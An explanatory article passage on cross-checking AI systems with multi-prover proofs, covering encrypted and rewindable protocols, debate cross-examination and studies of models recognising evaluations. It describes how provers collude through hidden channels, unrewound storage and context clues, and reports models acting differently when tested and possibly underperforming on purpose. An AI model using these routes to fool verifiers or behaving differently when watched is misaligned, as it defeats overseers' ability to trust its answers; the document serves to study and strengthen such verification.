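A toy scheme shows how this is possible. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, and the verifier's secret key is 37. To encrypt a bit, the verifier picks a random number a and a small error e. It sends a and 37a + e, adding 500 to the second number if the bit is 1.

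1. With a = 20 and e = 3, the bit 1 becomes (20, 243).
2. With a = 61 and e = −2, another 1 becomes (61, 755).
3. The machine adds the two pairs and gets (81, 998), without knowing what either contains.
4. The verifier subtracts 37 × 81, which is 997 modulo 1,000, and has 1 left over. That is much closer to 0 than to 500, so the decrypted bit is 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2.

Real schemes use a long list of secret numbers instead of one, and they let the machine multiply encrypted bits as well as add them, which is enough for any computation. Their security usually rests on learning with errors (LWE), the assumption that small errors like e make a large set of linear equations too hard to solve. *Spooky Encryption and its Applications* (Dodis, Halevi and colleagues, 2016) states the plain version of this assumption, in which the coefficients are uniformly random. Some faster schemes use equations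 with extra algebraic structure, and an attack that exploits that structure would not automatically break the plain version. A fast way to solve the plain equations would let the machine read every question.

Private information retrieval (PIR) is a narrower tool that lets one party fetch an entry from another party's table without revealing which entry, using messages much shorter than the table. The toy scheme gives a crude version with long messages. If the table is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the verifier wants the third entry, it sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The machine adds the ciphertexts at the positions where its table has a 1, and their sum decrypts to the third entry.

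A prover can use PIR by writing out its answers to all possible questions as a table. In *Spooky Interaction and its Discontents*, Dwork, Naor and Rothblum (2016) note that this works only when each answer depends on few bits of the verifier's messages. The table has 1,024 entries for a 10-bit question, but for a 100-bit question it would be far too long to write out, so the machine has to compute the answer homomorphically.

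### Spooky answers

In 2000 William Aiello and colleagues proposed using these tools to replace several provers with one machine. The verifier draws its questions as usual, encrypts each with a separate key and sends them all together. The machine then computes each answer under that question's own encryption. Since it can't read any of the questions, it seems unable to use one to answer another. But Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues soon pointed out problems in the security proof. According to Dodis and colleagues, the paper was already in a conference's proceedings when its authors withdrew it.

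The encryption guarantees that, for any machine with realistic computing power, each answer taken alone has the same probabilities whatever the other question is. Suppose instead that the probabilities of the answer to question s depended on the other question, t. An eavesdropper who had the ciphertext of t could then encrypt s with their own key, run the machine on both ciphertexts, decrypt the answer to s and learn something about t, which secure encryption rules out.

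Strategies with this property are called no-signalling, because neither prover could use them to send the other a message. If P(a, b | s, t) is the probability of answers a and b to questions s and t, then

- Σ over b of P(a, b | s, t) must be the same for every t;
- Σ over a of P(a, b | s, t) must be the same for every s.

Separated provers always meet these conditions, but so do some strategies that separated provers cannot carry out. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013), in *How to Delegate Computations*, give an example that fits the four-corner colouring test. If both questions name the same corner, both answers are the same colour, chosen at random from the three. If the corners differ, the answers are two different colours chosen at random. Each answer is a random colour whatever the other question was, so the strategy is no-signalling. It passes every round, whereas separated provers pass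 at most 11 rounds in 12.

The clause/variable game does no better. For each clause, the first prover can answer with a random one of the four assignments that differ from the violating one in an odd number of places. All four satisfy the clause, and each variable is true in exactly two of them. The second prover's answer can therefore match the first prover's and still be true or false with equal probability, whatever the clause was. This works for any formula with three variables per clause, however far it is from satisfiable.

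Dwork and colleagues called such behaviour spooky, after Einstein's phrase for quantum entanglement, and asked whether any encryption scheme would let a machine produce it. Dodis and colleagues showed that some schemes do, if LWE is hard. They start from a scheme in which a machine can combine ciphertexts made with two different keys. To decrypt the result, the verifier uses each key to get a number and adds the two numbers. With arithmetic modulo 1,000 again, the numbers might be 730 and 772, which add up to 502. This is close to 500, so the combined bit is 1.

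Now suppose the verifier treats the two numbers as separate answers. It rounds 730 to 500, which means 1, and 772 to 1,000, which means 0. The two bits still add to 1. If the machine first shifts the two numbers by random amounts that cancel out, rounding them separately gives the wrong total less than 0.6 percent of the time in this example. Each bit on its own then looks random, but the machine can make their sum equal any function it can compute from the two questions.

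For the colouring test, the machine needs a version of the attack with three values instead of two. It makes the two colours differ by 0 if the corners match and by 1 if they do not. Dodis and colleagues use this kind of attack to break the encrypted colouring test completely, although the encryption stays secure. Their LWE scheme requires all the keys to depend on one public random string. A second construction avoids this requirement but uses much stronger assumptions.

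### Tests that withstand spooky answers

A verifier can still use Aiello's method if the test is sound against every no-signalling strategy. Kalai and colleagues proved that encrypting the questions of such a test gives a sound one-round protocol in which a single machine plays all the provers. They also built a suitable test for any claim about the output of a program. If the program takes t steps on an input of length n, the test uses a number of provers polynomial in log t. The verifier runs in time n times a polynomial in log t, and the provers run in time polynomial in t.

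Their test resembles the polynomial encodings described earlier, but its soundness is harder to prove. The provers encode the value of every wire in a circuit that carries out the computation. If they pass the tests often enough, the reported inputs and output of any single gate are consistent, except with a probability that can be as small as 1/t³. If the provers answered from fixed tables, one could add up these probabilities over all the gates and conclude that the whole computation is almost certainly correct. But a no-signalling strategy gives probabilities only for groups of questions small enough to ask together, so the chance that all the gates are correct at once is not defined. Kalai and colleagues instead work through the circuit by induction, using only small groups of questions.

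No-signalling provers can establish less than separated ones because their best strategy is much easier to find. Both conditions are linear equations in the probabilities P(a, b | s, t), and the chance of winning is also linear in them. Finding the best strategy is therefore a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. For the four-corner test, the program has only 144 unknowns. For long claims, the number of unknowns is exponential in the claim's length, which limits these provers to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) gives the results for two provers.

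| Provers in a one-round protocol | Claims they can establish |
|---|---|
| one | AM |
| two, no-signalling | PSPACE |
| polynomially many, no-signalling | EXP |
| two, separated | NEXP |

For the same reason, the encrypted protocol covers claims about what a program outputs but not NP claims in general, such as the claim that a formula has a satisfying assignment. Aiello and colleagues had hoped to cover all of NP. The security proof also assumes that the encryption withstands attackers whose running time is exponential in the total length of the messages, so longer conversations need longer keys.

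The same idea can compress a long conversation with one prover into a single exchange. The verifier sends all its messages at once, and for each i it encrypts messages 1 to i together under the i-th key. The prover computes its i-th reply from that ciphertext, using only what it would have known at that point. Dwork and colleagues prove that encryption of ordinary strength is enough if the verifier's messages are coin tosses and the verifier needs very little memory. They suggest using this to show that a long search, such as one by a member of a Bitcoin mining pool, found nothing. They also construct a sound three-message proof that becomes unsound when compressed this way with any homomorphic encryption scheme known at the time.

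Another option is to use spooky-free encryption, which limits the machine to correlations that separated provers could produce. Dodis and colleagues define it and prove that it would make Aiello's original method work for NP. But the only homomorphic version they could build uses short non-interactive proofs for NP, which would already let a verifier check NP statements without the encryption.

### One question encrypted, the other in the open

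The attacks above need both ciphertexts to be available when the machine computes its answers. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game*, avoid this by asking the questions in turn. Their method, called a compiler because it translates any two-prover game into a protocol for one machine, has four messages:

1. The verifier sends question s in encrypted form.
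2. The machine computes an encrypted answer a and sends it back.
3. The verifier sends question t without encryption.
4. The machine answers b, also without encryption.

The machine has to settle a before it sees t, and it has to choose b without being able to read s. For an ordinary computer and a game small enough to write out in full, this is as good as having two separated provers:

1. Stop the machine just after it has sent its encrypted answer. Its reply to each possible t now depends only on its current state, so the replies form a table.
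2. The machine cannot read s, so it must produce each table about equally often whatever s is. Otherwise the tables would help someone break the encryption.
3. Two separated provers can draw a table with these same probabilities before the game starts. The prover that receives t answers from the table, and the prover that receives s gives the answer most likely to win against it. They do at least as well as the machine, apart from a tiny difference.

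The machine's chance of winning is therefore at most the value of the game, plus a term that quickly becomes negligible as the keys get longer. In the four-corner test, 53 runs with fresh keys bring a cheating machine's chance below 1 percent. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the tables behind MIP = NEXP, which are too long to write out.

It also fails for quantum computers, because getting one reply from a quantum state usually disturbs it, and the replies to different questions need not form a table. Physicists and cryptographers care about this case because a quantum computer can win some games more often than ordinary provers can. In the best-known Bell test, ordinary provers win at most 3/4 of the time and entangled provers about 85 percent. If a single machine scores above 3/4 in the compiled version, it is either a quantum computer or has broken the encryption.

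The compiler's inventors did not prove an upper limit on how often a quantum machine could win. *Bounding the quantum value of compiled nonlocal games* (2023) notes that one might have been able to win the compiled Bell test every time, as no-signalling provers can. *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024) ruled out such an advantage for all two-prover games in the limit of ever longer keys, and *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) did so for any number of provers. These results do not show how fast the limit is approached, so they do not help a designer choose a key length, as *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* (2025) points out. *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) addresses that gap.

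More recent work uses the compiler to check quantum computations. The protocol in Holler and Natarajan's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) lets an ordinary computer check a computation with g gates using resources only slightly more than proportional to g. The first such protocol, from 2018, needed resources proportional to g³. Holler and Natarajan's verifier mixes test rounds with rounds that do the real computation, and encrypts the inputs so that the machine cannot distinguish the two kinds of round, which is the same precaution as hiding repeat questions. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) generalises the compiler so that it can use any protocol in which a machine runs a quantum computation without seeing its contents.

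Encryption is a poor fit for questions that call for human judgement. An honest machine that has only the ciphertext cannot show the question to an expert or look it up on a website. Running a large language model on encrypted text would also take far more computing power than running it normally. The encryption might also be broken. Guan and colleagues cite an October 2026 preprint on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which much of today's encryption depends. Assuming the new results on 3SAT, the preprint gives an algorithm for this problem whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. LWE is a different problem, but its hardness is also unproven.

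### Saving the machine's state

A verifier that controls the machine doesn't need encryption. It can save a snapshot of the machine's state, ask a question, restore the snapshot and ask another. Guan and colleagues call this kind of protocol a rewindable interactive proof.

Formally, the prover is a function that takes the claim and a list of messages from the verifier and returns a reply. The verifier may query the function on any list of messages. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any such function can make the verifier accept a false claim, however long the function takes to compute. The snapshot must include the machine's source of random numbers, so that the same question from the same state always gets the same answer.

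Rewinding makes the machine answer from a fixed table, which is what the second prover was there to enforce. In the triangle game, two separated provers pass 5 rounds in 6 because the verifier can ask each of them about only one corner. A verifier that can rewind the machine asks about all three corners, restoring the snapshot after each answer. The triangle has no two-colouring, so the verifier catches the lie every time.

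Rewinding also has a large advantage in protocols with many questions. The verifier that asked 20 questions and used a second prover for spot checks needed 136 runs to bring the soundness error below 1 percent. With rewinding, a single run has an error of 1/3, the same as for a fixed table, so five runs are enough. Guan and colleagues also show how to turn any multi-prover protocol into a rewindable one with the same soundness error. The verifier labels each message with its intended prover and shows the machine only one prover's messages at a time.

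### Computations that consult a black box

Guan and colleagues designed their protocol for long computations that repeatedly consult a black box, such as an expert or a database. One of their examples is a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert could check everything, but that would be very expensive.

No efficient check works for every such computation, because if the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. The protocol therefore requires the computation to be robust. A computation is ε-robust on a given input if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. For example, suppose a computation takes a majority vote over 100 judgements, of which 70 are "yes". The outcome stays the same if any 19 answers change, but 20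 changes can produce a tie, so the computation is 0.19-robust. A wrong answer may also change later questions, so the definition compares each answer with the correct answer to the question actually asked.

Chen, Kalai and Xi introduced this condition in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026). They argue that it is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn is not worth much. Designers can often add robustness by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

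The rewindable protocol has three stages:

1. The machine runs the computation and writes a complete record of it, including every answer it claims to have got from the black box. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which spreads each entry over many places, and keeps the result in memory.
2. The verifier reads a few places of the encoded record, rewinding the machine each time, to check that the record describes a valid computation with the claimed output.
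3. It picks about 1.8/ε of the black-box calls at random, recovers the question and the claimed answer for each, and puts those questions to the black box itself.

If the output is false but the record is otherwise valid, robustness means that more than a fraction ε of the claimed answers must be wrong. The third stage misses all of them with probability at most 1/6. Allowing for errors in the other stages, Guan and colleagues prove that a false output is accepted with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol makes this probability arbitrarily small. Honest machines always pass. For a computation with n input bits, m output bits and S steps, one run uses the following resources, ignoring logarithmic factors.

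| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Verifier, once per computation | n + m + S |
| Verifier, for each input | n + m + 1/ε |
| Questions the verifier puts to the black box | 1/ε |
| Honest machine | n + m + S + 1/ε |

The verifier's work for each input thus does not grow with the length of the computation, except through the logarithms. The result also relativizes.

Chen and colleagues had already given protocols for robust computations without rewinding. In the simplest, no question to the black box depends on an earlier answer. If the computation makes L calls and its circuit has depth D, the verifier's time is roughly εLD + 1/ε + n. A robust computation is also robust for any smaller ε, so the verifier can pick the ε that minimizes this total. With 67 million calls and a depth of 100, the best choice still requires about 80,000 questions to the black box, ignoring logarithmic factors. With rewinding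 and an ε of 0.3, a few dozen questions are enough. Another of their protocols needs only about 1/ε questions without rewinding, but it relies on cryptography and is sound only against machines with limited computing power.

### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their black box is a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and identifies the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of the same image and checks whether it outputs a particular digit for most of them. The researchers chose 50 images for which this vote was correct and fairly robust, and set the soundness error at 2^−40. The table gives medians.

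| Black-box calls in the computation | Calls by the verifier | Time to run the computation directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^14 (about 16,000) | 75 | 3.73 microseconds | 172 | 237 |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 76 | 238 microseconds | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39 | 59.2 |
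| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The number of calls the verifier makes hardly changes because it depends only on robustness, which stayed near 0.31. At that level, the probability that about 76 random checks all miss the wrong answers is roughly 2^−41. The times understate how well the protocol would do in its intended use, because the classifier's answers were computed in advance and each call took less than a billionth of a second. If every call required a person or a large model, the verifier would save time on much smaller computations.

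The task was too easy to show that the protocol is needed. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could estimate a majority vote without any prover by sampling about as many views as it checked in the experiment. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and their test computations did neither. The experiment also did not involve a language model or a prover that tried to cheat.

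A second experiment compared rewinding with cryptography on a computation that has no black box. Flock is a state-of-the-art system for proving that a machine has correctly computed many values of the hash function BLAKE3. Its prover uses cryptography to commit to its answers. Guan and colleagues replaced these commitments with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For the largest batch, its time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

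Part of the gain comes from skipping the commitments, and part from a lower security setting. A cheating prover in Flock can keep trying in private until it finds a proof that passes, so the system uses a target of 128 bits of security. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, with the verifier watching, so 40 bits are enough. The comparison leaves out the overhead of saving and restoring the machine. The protocol restores the machine before every question, which for a large AI model means copying its state each time.

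### Memory outside the snapshot

Soundness depends on the restore erasing every trace of the earlier questions. Guan and colleagues warn that a prover can defeat the protocol if it has access to storage that the verifier does not rewind. In the triangle game, a machine that can write to an outside file records the corner it was asked about and the colour it gave. After the restore, it reads the file and picks a colour consistent with its first answer, so a verifier that compares two corners per round never catches it.

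The verifier therefore has to run the machine on trusted hardware or inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state the verifier can save. Restoring an earlier state is harder when the machine is an AI model that can use tools, because the verifier can restore the files on its own computer but not a website the model has edited or the memory of a person it has written to. And if the model runs on its developer's servers, the verifier has to trust the developer's claim that a restore took place.

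## What context and follow-up questions reveal

A verifier that keeps two provers in separate rooms can still carry messages between them, and some protocols require it to. The zero-knowledge proofs of Ben-Or and colleagues must protect the provers' secret as well as expose their lies, so the second prover needs assurance that the protocol allows the question and that it wasn't made up by a verifier trying to learn the secret. The first prover therefore authenticates the question before the verifier may put it to the second. In *New Perspectives on Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Crépeau and Yang (2018) point out that the provers must then also show that the authentication does not contain a message.

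Suppose the provers share a secret key and the first prover uses it to compute a short tag for the question. The verifier does not have the key, because it could then forge tags. Without the key, it cannot distinguish a genuine tag from a message to the second prover. In the triangle game, provers who answer red, blue and red for corners 0, 1 and 2 lose only when the first gets corner 2 and the second gets corner 0. The first prover can use one bit of the tag to signal whether it has corner 2. If it does, the second prover answers blue for corner 0, and the provers win every round.

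In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs: Unsound Foundations*, Crépeau and Yang (2017) reported that some published zero-knowledge protocols outright let the provers communicate through the verifier, which casts serious doubt on the protocols' claimed soundness. They revised one passage after Justin Holmgren pointed out an awkward statement about soundness, but kept the criticism.

MIP = NEXP holds despite this criticism. Yang (2013), in *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, had already shown that if zero-knowledge is not required, an existing protocol works for all of NEXP without letting the provers pass messages through the verifier. The zero-knowledge protocols of the time allowed this, so Yang built a new one that prevents it.

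### Splitting the verifier

A verifier can also help the provers without passing on any message. For example, it could take one bit from each prover and send each a random bit in return, chosen so that the two returned bits differ exactly when both provers sent a 1. Neither prover learns anything about what the other sent, but with these bits ordinary provers can win the best-known Bell test every time, instead of at most 75 percent of the time. A verifier is unlikely to do this deliberately, but a protocol in which it combines the provers' messages and reports back to them might have the same effect. In *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*, Crepeau and Yang (2018) warn that standard protocols may already contain such help.

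Their remedy is to split the verifier into parts:

- Each prover has its own local verifier and exchanges messages only with that one.
- The local verifiers share a string of random bits from the start, but do not communicate during the questioning.
- Afterwards, a final verifier reads all their records and accepts or rejects. It sends nothing to anyone.

The verifier then gives the provers nothing they could not have had without it. Crépeau and Yang say that if a designer cannot rewrite a protocol in this form, there is in general no way to assess its soundness. They add that most published protocols fit this form. The clause/variable game and the line-and-point test both fit because each local verifier can work out its own question from the shared random string.

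### Follow-up questions

A follow-up question often breaks this rule, because the verifier uses what one prover said to decide what to ask the other. Suppose that Daniel had questioned the elders like this:

1. He asks the first elder which tree he saw the couple under, and the elder names a mastic tree.
2. Wanting to test this answer, Daniel asks the second elder, "How far was the mastic tree from the gate?"
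3. The second elder realises that Daniel asked his partner about the tree and that his partner said mastic. He makes up a distance and never mentions an oak.

If the garden has eight kinds of tree and each elder picks one at random, they agree one time in eight. The follow-up gives the second elder the three bits he needs to agree every time. Daniel should have asked him "Which tree?" regardless of what the first elder had said.

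A neutrally worded question can still leak information about an earlier answer if the choice of question depends on that answer. If Daniel asks the second elder "Which tree?" only when the first has described the tree in detail, the question reveals that he has. The first elder can also use this rule deliberately. If his answer determines which of four questions his partner gets, he can send two bits through Daniel. Ten such follow-ups carry 20 bits, as much leakage as the 1,000-round clause test could withstand in the earlier example.

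A verifier can still ask a prover follow-up questions if they depend only on that prover's earlier answers. It can write a tree of questions in advance and give a copy to each local verifier. Honest provers who agree then follow the same path and get the same questions. If two provers answer differently, their paths separate, but those answers already give the verifier a contradiction. A tree ten questions deep with two branches at each step needs 1,023 questions, although each prover answers only ten.

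Some follow-up questions that depend on the other prover's answers are also safe. In the spot check of Babai and colleagues, the verifier could choose each question to the first prover based on that prover's earlier answers, then pick one of those questions at random and repeat it word for word to the second. The repeated question may reveal a lot about the first prover's earlier answers, but the second prover's replies still form a fixed table. A split verifier couldn't run this version, so splitting is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

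### Asking at the same moment

Drawing every question in advance prevents the provers from influencing what the verifier asks, but they could still communicate through a hidden channel. Asking both provers at the same moment leaves them less time to do so. Relativistic protocols place the provers so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late to affect the answers.

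Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so provers who must answer within a microsecond have to be at least 300 metres apart. Long messages require much greater distances because they take time to send. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* gives protocols for three-colouring in which each prover receives an edge of the graph and two three-valued symbols, and returns two more such symbols. For a graph with 10,000 vertices, the total is about 32 bits. Sending them at a billion bits per second takes 32 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 10 metres. An earlier protocol needed millions of bits, and at the same speed even one million would require a distance of 300 kilometres.

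If a language model takes one second to answer, the other prover would have to be 300,000 kilometres away to ensure that no signal could pass between them in that time. For such provers, a verifier has to rely on separate, unconnected machines and trust whoever runs them.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| All questions drawn in advance | Answers that steer the partner's questions | Messages over a hidden channel |
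| Both provers questioned at once, in a single round | The same, and messages sent after one prover has finished | Messages over a fast hidden channel |
| Distance and a strict deadline | Any direct message that could affect an answer | Messages that the verifier carries |

Keeping the provers far apart does not fix the authentication problem, because the second prover has to wait for the verifier to deliver the tag. It does not rule out entanglement either. If the design relies only on the speed of light, Crépeau and Yang recommend proving soundness against all no-signalling provers. None of these arrangements affects what a prover can infer from its own question.

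### Cross-examination in debate

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable person picks the winner. In late 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested it with human debaters and short physics puzzles. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They found that dishonest debaters often avoided being refuted by using a vague word and later choosing whichever meaning suited them.

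In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The meaning of "between" determines whether the mistake is in the first count, the second count or the addition.

| "Between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
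| both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | the addition counts 5 twice |
| only the upper end | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | the second count |
| only the lower end | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | the first count |
| neither end | 2, 3 | 7 | both counts |

No single meaning saves the whole argument, but a debater who knows which step is under attack can pick a meaning that saves that step. The honest debater could explain the trick, but the judge has little time and the debaters can use only a few words.

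Cross-examination stops a debater from switching the meaning of an ambiguous phrase. Each debater may question copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies cannot communicate with each other or see anything after that point. In the worked example, a copy defines "between 5 and 10" as more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater objects that only 7 fits, and the dishonest one cannot switch meanings without contradicting its copy. If the copy had included both 5 and 10, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead.

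The copy acts as the second prover. It can't fit its answer to the later debate because it has no access to it, and the debater's present version can't answer in its place. Rewindable proofs restore a saved state for the same reason. The judge doesn't have to read the questioning, since the questioner can quote just the answer that exposes a contradiction.

The method also works if the copies are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a dishonest debater's copies would give one value for some detail more than half the time, and the debater later claims another. The opponent can ask several copies about the detail, each with fresh randomness. With ten copies, the chance that none gives the first value is less than one in a thousand.

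People cannot make copies of themselves, so the researchers suggested debates between teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room and later answers a disputed question using only the notes their teammate had written up to an earlier point. The challenger's absent teammate then has to tell this answer from the debater's. The researchers had not tried this version, and readers quickly pointed out that a side that expects to lose should always challenge, because a blind guess is right half the time.

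Another reader noticed a weakness that also applies to models. A copy that could predict the rest of the debate could give the answer its later self would want. The question it is asked helps it predict. When the opponent asks exactly which endpoints "between" includes, the copy can infer that the dispute is about an endpoint. It still has to guess whether the opponent is attacking the first count, the second or the addition.

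Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues also worried that a debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates lose unless they show the same hand. If teammates always choose rock, an opposing copy can predict this and choose paper. If they choose randomly and independently, they match only one time in three. Random bits that teammates share and their opponents can't see would solve the problem, but all the copies start with the same information. The researchers thought that the game had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every side would want to keep, and that training models on it might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

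### What a model's context can give away

A language model receives much more than its question. It may also have instructions, earlier messages, files and tools, and each can contain clues about its partner's question:

- The wording may assume an earlier answer. "Was the bridge really open?" suggests that the partner said it was.
- The order may follow a habit. If the verifier always saves its repeat question until last, both provers know which answers have to match.
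- A file name may describe the partner's task. A label chosen from 16 possible tasks can carry four bits.
- The tools may differ from case to case. If a model gets a map only when its partner has a question about a route, the map reveals the subject.
- Shared memory can carry the whole question, if both models can read and write the same notes, logs or cached results.
- Something artificial may show that the question is a check. *OpenAI's *How we measure alignment** mentions inconsistent responses from tools, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour.

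In its own tests, OpenAI has seen models notice such signs of artificiality. The other entries follow from how cross-checking works. Realistic material does not fully solve the problem. OpenAI replays real conversations with identifying details removed and has a second model simulate the tools' responses, but inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

### Do models work out why someone is asking?

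Researchers have studied a related ability called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to psychology experiments, in which people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. A model that recognizes a test might do badly on purpose, or behave better than it would in real use.

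IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports the results of a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations. Its predecessor had identified 72 percent of them and disclosed its awareness 11 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 identified more but disclosed its awareness less often.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI in December 2026, examines whether people and other AI models can still catch AI agents that misbehave. It concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening. One pre-release test recorded how often Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

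Anthropic also examines the model's internal states. An investigator with tools for reading them reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in a larger share of transcripts than three earlier models, whose shares were 32 to 36 percent.

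In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives their figures and adds that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

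| Model | What the researchers counted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | evaluations that it correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | interactions in which it disclosed its awareness | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | test runs in which it considered whether this was an evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Hsu and Arnesen's six models | test runs in which they wrote that this was a test | 57.0–83.7% |
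| Hsu and Arnesen's six models | real tasks in which they wrote that this was a test | 4.6–23.5% |

The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are far apart because considering a possibility is different from acting on it. The 96 percent figure does not measure how well the model can distinguish tests from real work, since a model that always wondered whether it was being tested would score 100 percent. Hsu and Arnesen's figures are more useful here because they include false alarms. If half of all tasks were tests, a verifier who identified tests by whether one of Hsu and Arnesen's models voiced suspicion would be right 67 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model.

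Written reasoning may understate what models notice, as the gap between 80 and 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6 suggests. AISI also tested how difficult a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this may also be able to work out why it was asked a question without writing any of that reasoning down. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise.

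Training seems to encourage this kind of reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how models reason about grading and supervision. In OpenAI's account of the work, such reasoning became more common in its o3 model during parts of a training process aimed at capabilities, and the increase appeared in safety tests, ability tests and games. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. But Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found less unprompted awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in the earlier Sonnet 4.5.

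### Knowing it is a test and knowing what it checks

A model may be certain that it is in a cross-check and still have only a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which of 1,000 questions its partner received. The theory of two-prover games already allows for this awareness, because a game's value is defined for provers who know all its rules.

Awareness becomes dangerous when it lets a model tell one kind of question from another within the same protocol, such as repeat questions from the rest in the four-corner colouring test. A model that notices artificial tool responses might also notice the slightly different wording of repeat questions. But this is an inference from evaluation awareness, and the 67 to 90 percent figure does not apply to it. Hsu and Arnesen's models were distinguishing a constructed test from real programming work, and those two probably differ in many more ways than two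 questions from one verifier do.

The part of Hsu and Arnesen's study closest to cross-checking looks at what the models thought the test was for. In some runs, the model correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, and these runs succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. In others, the model thought it was about resisting prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material a model reads to take control of it. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it, and these runs succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.1 percent overall.

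These figures alone do not show that the guesses caused the difference, because the runs with wrong guesses may have differed in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success. Naming the correct objective or a wrong one changed its success substantially, in opposite directions.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, so the effect did not make them look safer than they were. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. But the experiment shows that models' behavior depends on what they infer a question is checking, and that they often infer this wrongly.

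Wrong guesses about a question's purpose can also mislead a verifier with two provers. If two honest models guess differently, they may give different answers, and the verifier would mistake the mismatch for a lie.

Hsu and Arnesen's models had no partner, and the other studies also measure whether a model recognises a test or reasons about its grading. To measure directly whether a model can guess its partner's question, researchers could give it its own question, in the context it would really have, and ask it to pick its partner's from a list. Giving another copy the question without the context would show how much the context helped. The copy without context would score above chance if the two questions were related, or if the model had a good sense of what verifiers usually ask.

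## Predicting the questions that are usually asked

Some questions are so obvious that provers can prepare for them even if none leak. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together should expect the verifier to ask what they ate, and two language models defending a faulty program should expect a question about how it handles unusual inputs.

### What the provers gain from a prior

A prior over questions is the probability a prover gives each possible question before it is asked. It may come from the subject, the verifier's past questions or a general sense of what people ask. In a two-prover game, the provers know the question distribution, so their prior matches it exactly, and predictable questioning by the verifier raises the game's value.

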